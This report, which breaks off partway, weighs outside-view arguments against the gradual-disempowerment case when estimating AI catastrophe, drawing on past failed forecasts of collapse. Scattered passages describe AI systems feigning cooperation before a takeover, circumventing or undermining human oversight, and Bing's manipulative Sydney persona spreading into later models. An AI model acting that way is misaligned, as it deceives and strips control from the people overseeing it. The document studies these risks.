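# Outside-view reasoning, slow loss of control and estimates of AI catastrophe

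## The question and the ideas it rests on

Humanity could in principle lose control of its future to artificial intelligence without a single decisive event. Firms, ministries and armies would hand over one task after another, each time for a sensible reason, until people had little say in what happened and no practical way to regain it. Researchers disagree about how likely this is. Published estimates of AI catastrophe in general run from about 0.1% to more than 70%. The disagreement is partly about AI and partly about forecasting, especially how far to trust a detailed argument about something that has never happened before.

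Three people who have read the same papers could still disagree about the risk. Ruth gives 50% to a slow loss of human control this century. She has followed the argument step by step and can't find the step at which people would reliably stop. Martin gives 2%. He may not be able to say where Ruth's argument fails, but he has noticed that clever people often predict slow collapses, with arguments that look sound at the time, and that these collapses seldom happen. Ines thinks they are arguing about the wrong question. If the worst outcome is permanent, she considers even 2% far too high, and many years without disaster do little to reassure her about an event that would happen only once.

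No measurement can currently settle the matter between them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes loss of control as a risk whose "likelihood, nature, and timing remain uncertain". So each of the three relies on a general idea about what counts as evidence. Martin's idea comes from a committee that was writing a school textbook.

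### The inside view and the outside view

In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team in Israel developing a high-school curriculum on judgement and decision making. About a year in, he asked everyone to write down how many months the team would need to produce a complete draft for the Ministry of Education. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's expert on curriculum design how other teams that had started from scratch had fared from the same stage onwards. The expert said that about 40% of them had given up, and he could not recall any of the others finishing in less than seven years or taking more than ten. He thought the present team was slightly below average.

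*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) reports that the team quietly dropped the subject, carried on, and finished some eight years later. Kahneman recalled in McKinsey Quarterly that the ministry had lost its enthusiasm by then and that no one ever used the textbook. Oddly, the expert had joined in the first round of guesses even though he already knew the facts that contradicted them.

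The first round of guesses came from an inside view, a forecast based on a causal account of the particular case, here the team, its chapters and its rate of progress. The expert's second answer was an outside view, a forecast based on how similar past cases turned out, setting aside the current case's details. The past cases a forecaster chooses as comparable are the reference class, here the earlier curriculum teams. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that class, here 40% for giving up.

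It helped that the expert knew several close cases that had ended in similar ways. Nobody has a list of civilisations that automated their economies, so an outside view on AI has to start from a looser comparison, and different comparisons give very different base rates. Kahneman and Lovallo were also explaining why planners are too hopeful about their own projects, whereas Martin uses the outside view to argue against too much fear about everybody's future. That is an extension of their finding, though perhaps a fair one.

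By 2021 people were using the term for much more than this. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who had once urged his readers to take the outside view far more often, asked them in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) to stop using the term. He listed what people called taking the outside view, drawing on his memory of hundreds of conversations. Some counted similar past cases. Others extended a trend line, averaged several methods by feel, or adjusted an estimate to offset a bias they suspected in themselves or their friends. Some deferred to expert surveys or conventional wisdom. Some stated a low "prior" based only on intuition, and some had only noticed that the claim sounded like science fiction, which Kokotajlo called the anti-weirdness heuristic. He put one model of AI timelines, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, on both this list and his list of inside views. He guessed that about a fifth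 of all uses involved a reference class.

It bothered Kokotajlo that people were using the good reputation of reference-class forecasting to give hunches credibility. He quoted someone who had argued that only outside-view considerations could help in understanding an AGI takeoff (a rapid rise of AI that can match people at most intellectual work), since nobody has ever seen one. Kokotajlo thought this was exactly backwards, because the outside view would work best if there had been many takeoffs to count.

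One reviewer of the post objected to dropping the terms, answering that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy" but still need those words. Another kept using both terms for a looser contrast, between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view*, a short reference entry, starts with the narrow definition and then records other senses, including the contrast between what a person concludes alone and what they conclude after taking other people's views into account.

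The narrow sense of "outside view" is the useful one for the dispute over AI, and from here on the term means only that. If Martin can list past predictions of slow collapse and count how many came true, he has an outside view, and Ruth can dispute the list. If the idea merely reminds him of a doomsday cult, he might still be right, but he has no base rate, and his 2% deserves none of the credit a base rate would give it. Trends, analogies and deference to experts can all be good evidence, but this report refers to them by their own names.

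### Slow and sudden loss of control

The more familiar picture of AI catastrophe is a takeover, in which AI systems with their own goals, perhaps after feigning cooperation, move against human institutions and win quickly. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a route that needs no plot and no sudden jump in ability. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do largely because these systems cannot run without people. As AI does more of the work, that dependence weakens, and institutions can move away from what humans want without anyone deciding that they should. At the end of this process, humans are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

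Drift is the slow movement itself, a cumulative change in who or what steers society, or in the values that guide it, without a single decisive event. Much drift has nothing to do with AI and harms only the people at the top. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, gave an example in a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin in August 2025. The English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution owned the land, had the political connections and could see the factories going up, but still missed out on most of the new wealth.

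Gradual loss of control, or gradual disempowerment, is the special case in which humans lose effective influence over the economy, the state and culture to AI systems and have no practical way to regain it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegation alone is weak evidence of such a loss, since people may keep the right to decide, the means to replace the systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A forecast of permanent disempowerment therefore needs separate evidence that authority passes to AI, that human agency shrinks as a result, and that every realistic means of restoring that agency disappears.

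Loss of control can be classified by its speed and by how it comes about, and the two are easy to confuse. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes passive loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions because of competition or trust, from active loss of control, in which AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) lists speed separately, on a range from a quick and overt takeover to a slow build-up of threats and vulnerabilities. Passive and slow loss of control usually go together, but a government could hand its air defences to an AI system in one afternoon, and a scheming system could spend ten years undermining human oversight.

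A gradual loss of control can also lead to a sudden one. Duvenaud thinks the most likely future is partial gradual disempowerment followed by a coup or some other fast seizure of power, perhaps after machines have taken over much of the military's work. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a scenario in which lesser harms from AI accumulate until they trigger an irreversible collapse. Whether such scenarios count as gradual depends on how the forecasting question is written, so two people who expect the same events can report different numbers for "gradual" loss of control. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts both Kasirzadeh's scenario and Kulveit's. He objects that the only feedback in them makes matters worse, so society slides towards disaster with no real opposition. Based on history, he would expect conflict and reversals.

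Unlike a takeover, a gradual loss of control might not be obvious even after it has happened, which makes it awkward to forecast. In the longer 80,000 Hours transcript of his interview, Duvenaud compares humanity to a turkey that takes each day's feeding as further evidence of the farmer's good intentions. Some of his colleagues are working on an index of disempowerment, and he expects problems with nearly any measure they choose. For example, the share of GDP that goes to humans would be open to dispute if AI-human hybrids campaigned to count as human. Without an agreed measure, nobody can score Ruth's or Martin's forecast.

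### What the percentages measure

A single figure for "doom" or "AI risk" can refer to several outcomes. The plainest is extinction. Another is mass death, after which the survivors may or may not rebuild. A third is permanent loss of control, which might kill nobody. Sienicki and Sienicki allow that people could lose control yet survive and prosper materially. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The figure can also include futures that are worse than the present but recoverable, such as a decade of mass unemployment or a bad regime that eventually falls. "Catastrophe" here means an outcome that kills a large share of humanity or permanently removes its control over its future, so it excludes recoverable bad futures.

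One person can consistently hold very different probabilities for these outcomes. Ruth could give AI a 4% chance of causing extinction this century and a 10% chance of killing more than half of humanity, extinction included. Her 50% is for permanent loss of control, and most of it covers futures in which people are alive and possibly comfortable. She might put another 25% on serious trouble that people later fix. If Martin meant extinction when he said 2%, he and Ruth differ by two percentage points on that question and may never have discussed permanent loss of control.

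The phrase "loss of control" does not specify an outcome either. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) finds the discourse around it "both diverse and divided". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found disagreement even on whether the loss is reversible. Their strictest category is for permanent and maximally severe events such as extinction, and they left human disempowerment out of their study because of its uncertain nature. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes disempowerment. Its definition covers passively ceding control, and it names the gradual growth of AI's economic, cultural and governmental influence as one way this could happen. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the definition in the current International AI Safety Report,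 under which regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". Because that definition includes losses that could be reversed, a forecaster who uses it should give a higher estimate than one who is asked about permanent loss.

The published estimates have the same problem. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting, has asked domain experts and superforecasters about AI. Superforecasters are generalists chosen for proven accuracy on short-range questions. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) gives figures from the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute also ran a smaller exercise with 22 people who disagreed about the risk. It asked them about existential catastrophe, which usually includes permanent ruin of humanity's prospects as well as extinction.

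| Who | Outcome | Period | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | Human extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% | 80,000 Hours |
| Superforecasters | Human extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% | 80,000 Hours |
| Concerned experts | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | By 2100 | 20% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Sceptics, mainly superforecasters | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.12% | Forecasting Research Institute |
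| Sceptics about AI risk | Catastrophic outcomes from AI | 1,000 years | 30% | 80,000 Hours |
| David Duvenaud | Loss of almost everything he values | By 2100 | 70–80% | Wiblin |
| David Duvenaud | The same, if a flourishing non-human future counted as good | By 2100 | 5–10% | Wiblin |

Duvenaud's estimate of 70–80% is for a world in which people may not literally be dead but the forces in charge of civilisation no longer aim at anything he would recognise as valuable. When Wiblin asked what he would say if he thought well of a dynamic future full of competing non-human minds, his estimate dropped to 5–10%. It fell by a factor of about ten because he changed which futures he counted as bad, not what he expected to happen.

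The period an estimate covers also matters, as the sceptics' 30% shows. The yearly hazard is the probability that the catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before, and the cumulative risk is the probability that it happens at least once within a stated period. A constant hazard of 1% a year gives a cumulative risk of slightly more than 50% by 2100. So Ruth need not expect anything dramatic in any particular year, but she does need a reason to think that the hazard would persist while people reacted to it.

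Ines relies instead on the idea of a heavy-tailed distribution, in which rare extreme values account for much of the average. If a danger kills 100 people a year in 99 years of a century and a million in the remaining year, the average is about 10,000 deaths a year, almost entirely because of the one bad year. Someone who lived through only the other 99 years would put the average at 100. If harms from AI are distributed this way, Martin's record of false alarms (warnings of events that did not happen) could be entirely accurate and still be poor evidence about the outcome that worries Ines.

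## The case for discounting predictions of slow collapse

Martin's 2% rests on a list of failed predictions. The list would be stronger evidence if there were a reason to expect more such failures. The philosopher Stefan Schubert proposed one in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016). He argued that people who predict disasters often underestimate how hard others will work to avoid them. They assume that society will sleepwalk into a danger it can see, a tendency Schubert called sleepwalk bias. His examples include Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would fail to head off a revolution, forecasts of environmental ruin, and the Y2K computer bug.

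Schubert gave two causes. The first is that extending a trend is much easier than predicting how people will respond to it. Predicting the response means guessing what frightened voters, ministers and engineers will do, perhaps with tools that nobody has invented yet. The second is that people confuse warnings with forecasts. A warning describes what will happen unless people act, while a forecast is what the speaker would bet on after considering how people are likely to act. He thinks people slide between the two, and that they have a motive to. Everyone knows that somebody will do something, so "disaster if nobody acts" alarms few people, while "disaster is likely" gets attention. Such statements are too gloomy when listeners treat them as forecasts.

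A commenter on the post quoted a blunter version of the argument by Scott Adams, the cartoonist who drew *Dilbert*. Adams's law of slow-moving disasters holds that humanity always finds a way to avoid a slow disaster it can see coming. His evidence was that the world had not run out of food or oil, fought an all-out nuclear war or been ruined by American debt. Others objected that the deficit had shrunk but the debt was still growing, and that the Cold War ended because the Soviet Union fell apart, which surprised most people and is hardly an example of foreseeing a disaster and avoiding it. Schubert didn't defend the law either. He was offering one reason for less pessimism, which other reasons might outweigh, so a single slow disaster that people foresaw and failed to stop would refute Adams's law but not Schubert's claim.

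### Population, famine and metals

A clear example of a forecast made by extending a curve is a 1960 paper in *Science*, in which the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his co-authors calculated that world population would accelerate towards infinity on 13 November 2026. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, recounts that they expected human ingenuity to keep people fed, and so thought their descendants would be "squeezed to death" instead of starving. The date has passed, the population is about 8.3 billion, and demographers now worry about falling birth rates in dozens of countries.

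Sceptics usually name Thomas Malthus first, but he was more careful. His *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) argued that unchecked population grows by doubling, while food supply grows only by a fixed amount each time. In his illustration, each increase takes 25 years, so after 225 years there would be 512 units of people for every 10 units of food. He expected hunger and misery to hold population down long before it reached that ratio. He predicted permanent poverty for most people but gave no date. By 2023, 225 years after the essay, population had doubled about three times instead of nine, and people were far better fed.

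The historian Bret Devereaux explains Malthus's error in *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025). Malthus's logic follows from his premises, but he was writing just as death rates in Britain began to fall ahead of birth rates. This produces a burst of growth that he mistook for the normal state of things. Each society has so far gone through it only once, because birth rates later fall too. Farming also improved faster than he assumed. Devereaux expects the population to peak at around 10.5 billion later this century, and farmers can already grow enough food for that many people. These changes happened mostly because farmers wanted bigger harvests and couples wanted smaller families, with hardly any deliberate effort to prove Malthus wrong.

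The biologist Paul Ehrlich did attach dates to his predictions. In the original edition of *The Population Bomb* (1968), he wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. The revised edition of 1971 changed this to "the 1970s and 1980s". He expected at least ten million people, most of them children, to die in each year of the 1970s, and worse to follow before the end of the century. Some of this was plainly a forecast, since he said the famines would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". A few lines later, he warned that extra food would only postpone the end unless governments also controlled population. The forecast and the warning appear in the same paragraph, which is the slide that Schubert describes.

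The mass starvation never came. Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026), a hostile piece on Ehrlich's legacy, gives 1.1 million famine deaths for the whole of the 2010s, which compares with ten million a year. New crops and farming methods had raised harvests in poor countries, in what became known as the Green Revolution. Environmental History's *Remembering Paul Ehrlich* notes that Norman Borlaug, who won the 1970 Nobel Peace Prize for his part in it, sided with Ehrlich in his Nobel lecture and called the gains a temporary reprieve. Then birth rates fell as well. Ehrlich had written that there was "no sign" of such a fall in most poor countries, and he compared optimists about birth rates to someone who mistakes a slightly milder 22 December for the approach of spring. According to Devereaux, birth rates have since fallen in practically every society that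 has become richer and better educated, often faster than they did in Europe.

False alarms can also do harm. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, points out that Ehrlich wanted the United States to help India with coercive sterilisation, and that the Indian government sterilised more than eight million people in 1976 and 1977, sometimes making ration cards depend on the operation. Dorling, in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, says the work of Ehrlich and his wife encouraged both that programme and China's one-child policy, and also helped spread contraception and women's control over their own fertility. It is hard to establish how much either government would have done without *The Population Bomb*, but measures taken to prevent a feared disaster can clearly do terrible harm to the people subjected to them.

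Ehrlich's most famous defeat, a bet with the economist Julian Simon, is weaker evidence than his famine forecasts. In 1980 Simon bet him that raw materials would not become more expensive. Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, with $200 on each, and they agreed to compare inflation-adjusted prices ten years later. All five fell, and Ehrlich posted a cheque for $576. Hannah Ritchie reran the bet for other decades in Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) and found that each man would have won about half the time. *Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) found that Ehrlich had the edge from 1900 to 2008. *The Simon–Ehrlich bet re‐examined* (Pooley and Tupy, 2020) found that Simon would have won 69.9% of the bets between 1900 and 2019, excluding the war years.

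So ten years was too short to test either man's theory. Ritchie still sides with Simon because the five prices have barely moved since 1900, even though the world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel a year. A persistent shortage would have pushed prices up.

### *The Limits to Growth* and the year 2000

The most sophisticated prediction on the usual lists has not failed yet. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) reported on a computer model of population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources. Its main conclusion, quoted in Wikipedia's article on the book, was that if existing trends continued unchanged, the world would reach the limits to growth within a hundred years, by 2072, and the most likely result would be a "sudden and uncontrollable decline" in population and industrial capacity. This prediction is conditional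 and much slower than the one sceptics often attribute to the book, that the world would run out of resources by the 1990s or so. In the model's standard run, according to an article on the website Resilience, industrial output falls from the mid-2020s and population from the mid-2030s.

Several researchers have compared the model with later data. Graham Turner found a good fit in the 2010s. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, found that growth stopped within about a decade in both of the closest scenarios, though only one led to collapse. Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted the model's inputs to match the data better and still got overshoot and collapse in the coming decade. These checks support the book less than they appear to, because they mostly compare curves over years when nearly everything was rising. Herrington herself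 notes that the differences between scenarios were rarely big. The turning point is what matters here, and the model places it around now, so Martin can't count the prediction as a false alarm before the 2030s at the earliest.

The introduction to *Limits to Growth* opens with a warning that nobody can score. In 1969 U Thant, the UN Secretary-General, said that member states had perhaps ten years to form a global partnership on arms, the environment and population. Otherwise, he feared, these problems would grow "beyond our capacity to control". No such partnership existed by 1979, but nobody can determine whether the problems had passed beyond control, because he never said how to tell.

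Everyone could check the Y2K predictions on a known date. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they would treat the year as 1900. Predictions ranged from absurd interest bills to the failure of banks and power grids. Companies and governments spent several years fixing the code, and common estimates put the cost in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The day brought only minor trouble. Critics of the spending point out that countries such as Italy prepared less and also came through well. Defenders reply that those countries had fewer old systems and benefited from software that suppliers had already repaired. The bug was real, though some of the money spent on it was probably wasted.

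Y2K was also unusually easy to address. It had a known cause and a fixed deadline, and a bank that repaired its own code protected itself whatever its rivals did.

### The argument in 2026

Ben Landau-Taylor applies this history to AI in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). He says intellectuals begin by describing something that could destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and they are usually right. Some of them then use looser assumptions to vividly describe it happening within a decade or two. Journalists and activists drop the caveats, the public waits for twenty or thirty years, and most people then lose interest without anyone admitting an error. He thinks fears of AI have followed this course so far. He considers the leap from "possible in principle" to "soon" the weak step in every case, and complains that elaborate models disguise a shared hunch.

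This argument is stronger than a list of failures because it points to a step in Ruth's reasoning that a critic can ask her to defend. It weakens dated predictions of extermination more than predictions of a slow loss of control, for which the date matters less. Landau-Taylor also concedes that technology becomes more destructive over time, and that the pattern can't tell anyone whether to fear an apocalypse in five years or five hundred. He wants people to judge each prediction on its technical merits.

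A cruder form of the argument is the internet slogan "nothing ever happens", meaning that predicted upheavals don't happen. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander admits that over-applying it is one reason he leaves a 25% chance that AGI, which he defines as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, arrives after 2045. He also wants to leave room for what he calls the outside view, meaning that some smart people expect a late date, but neither reason involves a count of past cases.

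*Always Account for Adaptation* builds most directly on Schubert's argument. In early March 2020, its author was buying beans and hand sanitiser in a Helsinki supermarket, convinced that society would not react to Covid in time. By the next week the bean shelf was empty, and soon most governments had responded, many of them aggressively and some clumsily. The author now expects society to adapt to AI too. If agents that read random websites become too risky, people will restrict them to approved sites. If AI can argue convincingly for anything, people will stop being persuaded by arguments that sound convincing. Much of the damage would then be inconvenience and expense.

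That is plausible for fraud, hacking and propaganda, where the victims soon learn that they can't trust something they relied on. It applies poorly to a gradual loss of control, in which each handover goes well for whoever makes it and nobody has the bad experience that would teach them to stop.

### False alarms and averted disasters

How much past failed warnings should lower an estimate of AI catastrophe depends on why the predicted disasters did not happen. Suppose 19 of 20 warnings comparable to the one about AI were not followed by disaster. If none of those 19 threats was real, one warning in 20 was right, and the next has about a 5% chance of being right.

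Now suppose nine of the 19 threats were imaginary and ten were real, but people averted the real ones with great effort. Including the disaster that did happen, 11 of the 20 warnings described real threats, and people stopped all but one. The chance that the next warning comes true is the chance that the threat is real times the chance that the response fails, or 11/20 × 1/11, which is again 5%. This time the figure holds only if people try as hard as before, and it rises to 55% if nobody responds.

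| Why the 19 disasters did not happen | Risk with the usual response | Risk if there is a 20% chance of no response | Risk with no response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the threats was real | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Nine were imaginary, and people averted ten | 5% | 15% | 55% |
| People averted all 19 | 5% | 24% | 100% |

The same record of 19 failures in 20 fits all three rows, so choosing between them requires looking at the individual cases, and the history is mixed. Von Foerster's infinity belongs with the imaginary threats, and Malthus's trap mostly does too. Y2K, smog and acid rain belong with the averted ones. Landau-Taylor lists smog and acid rain among the failed apocalypses, even though by his own account wealthy countries got rid of much of their pollution by requiring expensive equipment throughout the 1970s. Ehrlich's famines fall in between, since the Green Revolution was a deliberate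 campaign against hunger, but the longer-run fall in birth rates mostly wasn't the result of one.

The two main arguments on Martin's side are also in tension over how many of the threats were real. Landau-Taylor's works best if most were hollow, while Schubert's requires many to have been real, because he credits determination and ingenuity with preventing the disasters. Someone who accepts Schubert's explanation can lower their estimate of the risk but has no grounds for relaxing, because, as Schubert himself said, optimistic predictions may be self-defeating too.

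A self-defeating prediction changes behaviour in a way that makes it less accurate. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* describes how a high estimate can prompt action and lower the risk, while a low one can breed complacency and raise it. A commenter on the piece showed that forecasters can usually still give an honest number. Suppose the risk is 40% if the public hears "0%", falls steadily as the announced figure rises, and reaches 10% if the public hears "100%". A forecast of 40% will be too high, because announcing it lowers the risk to 28%. A forecast of 31% will be right, because the risk after that announcement is also about 31%. Such a figure exists as long as the risk changes smoothly with the announcement, so alarmists can't excuse every missed forecast by saying that the warning lowered the risk.

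A simpler remedy, which the piece recommends, is to give separate forecasts for separate responses. Alexander, for example, estimates the chance that the first AI systems too powerful for humans to stop would want to eliminate humanity. He puts it at 50% if companies pursue safety only as far as normal corporate incentives encourage, and at 20% given the effort they now make. These are one person's judgements about a sudden catastrophe, but they show how much his estimate depends on the assumed response. Ruth and Martin don't say what response their estimates of 50% and 2% assume. She may be assuming that society will carry on as it is, while he assumes that it will recognise the danger and act.

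### Disasters that arrived anyway

Commenters on Schubert's post offered counterexamples. The crisis that led to the First World War took over a month to unfold, which gave diplomats enough time to find a way out, but they failed to. Before 2008, traders took risks because they believed the authorities had learned to prevent serious recessions. Schubert replied that he had never denied that sleepwalking occurs, and that he needed to know whether people had wrongly predicted that somebody would act. The 2008 crisis seems to qualify, since traders were reckless partly because they expected a competent rescue.

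Fisheries are a closer match for slow collapse. Inshore fishermen off Newfoundland complained of shrinking catches during the 1980s, but the Canadian government overestimated the cod stock and set quotas based on its estimates. It closed the fishery in 1992, after most of the cod were gone.

The Second World War is harder to classify. After 1918, Landau-Taylor writes, nearly every Western thinker worried that another war would destroy civilisation. Governments spent two decades trying to prevent one, setting up the League of Nations and signing a treaty limiting warships. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin predicted that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. The war came anyway and killed about 7% of Europe's people, and closer to 40% in the worst-hit regions, but civilisation survived. Landau-Taylor treats this as a failed prophecy of apocalypse, which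 is a fair description of Baldwin's prediction. But anyone who had argued in 1932 that statesmen would surely avoid a war they all dreaded would have been badly wrong.

Some warnings on the lists came true and then stopped bothering people. The blogger algon33 argues that machines did put textile workers out of work, coffee houses did breed revolutionaries, and books did weaken the habit of memorising poems. The predicted ruin mostly did not follow, or later generations did not regard it as ruin. This matters for drift, because a count of "failed" warnings may include changes that happened much as predicted. (There is also an obvious gap in any such count: nobody would be around to list a warning of extinction that came true.)

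Covid can be used as evidence for either side. Jacob Zucker, in *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*, grants that the slogan is right about most predicted catastrophes and is a sensible default, but he thinks it fails when there is no good precedent. On 31 January 2020 Vox tweeted that the new virus would not become a deadly pandemic, and even Kelsey Piper, one of its more worried reporters, wrote publicly of a death toll that might reach tens of thousands. Millions died, so Vox was wrong to think that society would not need to respond. The Helsinki shopper's mistake was to think that it would not respond. People noticed Covid because a pandemic can go from a few cases to a national emergency in weeks. It is unclear whether they would notice a loss of control that took twenty years.

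### Whether society would sleepwalk into this one

Schubert later listed five conditions that make sleepwalking more likely. They help with the AI case because we can ask whether a particular threat meets them, instead of arguing from averages.

**Speed.** People may fail to react because the catastrophe arrives too fast. Martin's case is strongest here, since a gradual loss of control is slow by definition, but even a gradual loss could take only a few years. Alexander gives a 50% chance that less than ten years will pass between AGI and the point at which humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them, possibly because AI already controlled too much of the government and economy. He gives a 25% chance that it will take less than three. For comparison, thirteen years passed between the first paper linking industrial chemicals to ozone loss and the treaty that restricted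 them. *Always Account for Adaptation* also allows that adaptation could fail if AI capabilities were secret, concentrated and sudden.

**Visibility.** It may be unclear whether the catastrophe will happen, or the relevant people may find it hard to observe. Schubert gave AGI as a possible example. Gradual loss of control meets this condition more fully than a takeover would, since researchers have not yet agreed on what to measure. As worded, Adams's law does not apply here, because it covers only disasters that humanity can see coming.

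**Salience.** People may see the problem and still care more about something nearer, as Schubert thinks they do with climate change. Alexander gives a 50% chance of a "warning shot" before the point of no return, meaning an AI disaster or near-disaster as frightening as the attacks of 11 September 2001. Such an event might well prompt governments to act against rogue AI systems. It is less clear that a firm would take its accounting back from AI, or that a ministry would take back its benefits decisions, when AI was doing both more cheaply. The slow version of the risk probably meets this condition of low salience, though a wave of job losses could change that quickly.

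The AI case looks bad on conflict and free-riding. A company or country that holds back bears the burden alone and shares the benefit with its rivals, whereas a bank that repaired its own Y2K bug protected itself. Alexander gives a 15% chance that negotiations with China would produce a well-designed pause in AI development, even if the United States decided today that it wanted one. He does see reasons for China to agree, including that it is behind in the race and would gain time.

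The problem may turn out to be technically harder than people first thought. Nobody knows yet whether this is true of making AI systems safe, though Alexander's drop from 50% to 20% reflects some optimism that effort will help. Making AI systems safe would not be enough to prevent gradual loss of control, because people can hand over their influence to systems that work exactly as intended.

AI therefore meets the visibility and conflict conditions fairly clearly, and probably the salience condition too. Whether it meets the difficulty condition is an open question, and speed depends on how gradual the loss of control turns out to be. Schubert did not say how many conditions are needed. The decline of the Newfoundland cod was a similar case. It took years, but officials misjudged the stock, jobs took priority over fish at the time, and no fleet gained by holding back alone. Martin can reasonably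 cut Ruth's estimate if she assumes that nobody will respond. To justify cutting it from 50% to 2%, he would need some evidence that people respond to problems like the cod decline as well as they responded to Y2K.

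## The case for a high probability of gradual loss of control

Canada closed the Newfoundland cod fishery too late, but its ministers still answered to voters and its government could still enforce a ban. Ruth expects that a gradual loss of control to AI will weaken the institutions people would use to stop it. The responses that encourage Martin all came from societies that depended on their people to function, and she thinks AI will end that dependence.

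Kulveit and colleagues released the fullest version of this argument in January 2025 and presented it later that year at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. They try to show that ordinary incentives, many of them already at work, would be enough to cause a gradual loss of control, but they give no probability of their own.

### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues think two kinds of influence keep economies, governments and cultures roughly in line with what people want. People exert explicit influence when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. They also have implicit influence because these systems depend on human work and thought. The implicit kind may matter more, and it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

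Their example from the economy is a cup of coffee. Customers can reliably buy one because farmers, hauliers and baristas want to earn a living, and customers have money because they earn it by working too. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If machines did most of the work, workers would no longer receive most of the money, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want.

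Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete for those jobs too. Many economists would object that even if machines were better at everything, people could still gain from trading with them, so there would always be work for people at some wage. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud accepts the theory but doubts that it would help much. He points out that firms don't want to hire 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour, because unreliable workers are more trouble than they are worth. Wiblin adds that machines might eventually do the work for less than it costs to feed a person.

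Wages might give no early warning. In a simplified model in the paper, they rise while AI automates the first tasks and then collapse before automation is complete. Higher pay in 2030 would therefore be weak evidence against Ruth's forecast. This is rather convenient for her, since falling wages would support it. She should at least agree that several decades of heavy automation with rising wages would count against it.

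Governments depend on people in much the same way. They need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and Kulveit and colleagues attribute much of the spread of public education and political rights to that need. Even a dictator needs police officers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Duvenaud says that being needed limits how bad people's lives can get, but AI could generate the tax revenue, do the clerks' work and run much of the security apparatus.

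The closest thing to a test is the rentier state, whose government lives mainly on oil or similar income and has less need of its citizens' taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe such governments as more independent of their people. Norway is a difficult case for them because it was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Today's democracies would likewise have courts, parties and elections in place when the money from AI arrived. Pensioners are also a difficult case, since most have stopped working yet do well out of elections in many rich countries. Ruth could answer that pensioners are protected by living among workers who expect to retire one day and want the system to last, and that this protection would disappear if nobody worked.

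The argument about culture is the least developed of the three. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as competing for human attention and spreading from person to person. An idea that ruins its believers tends to disappear with them. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he says believed in neither violence nor sex. But if AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates, a harmful idea could spread without healthy human believers.

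One small example began in early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes manipulative persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, behaves similarly after a few lines of prompting. They accept that Sydney did little harm. The episode is evidence that a pattern of behaviour can spread partly through machines, but only weak evidence that machines could turn a whole culture against human interests.

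### Competition and spillover

Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition would put anyone who chose to keep humans in charge at a disadvantage. A firm that makes its AI systems wait for human approval will be slower than a rival that doesn't. Firms that employ people must also comply with minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, few of which have an equivalent for AI. Once firms and students expect machines to take over a skill, they stop investing in it, which makes machines more likely to take it over. Duvenaud thinks the public could also come to prefer machines, and that putting a human surgeon in charge would then look as reckless as handing the scalpel to a child visiting a parent's workplace.

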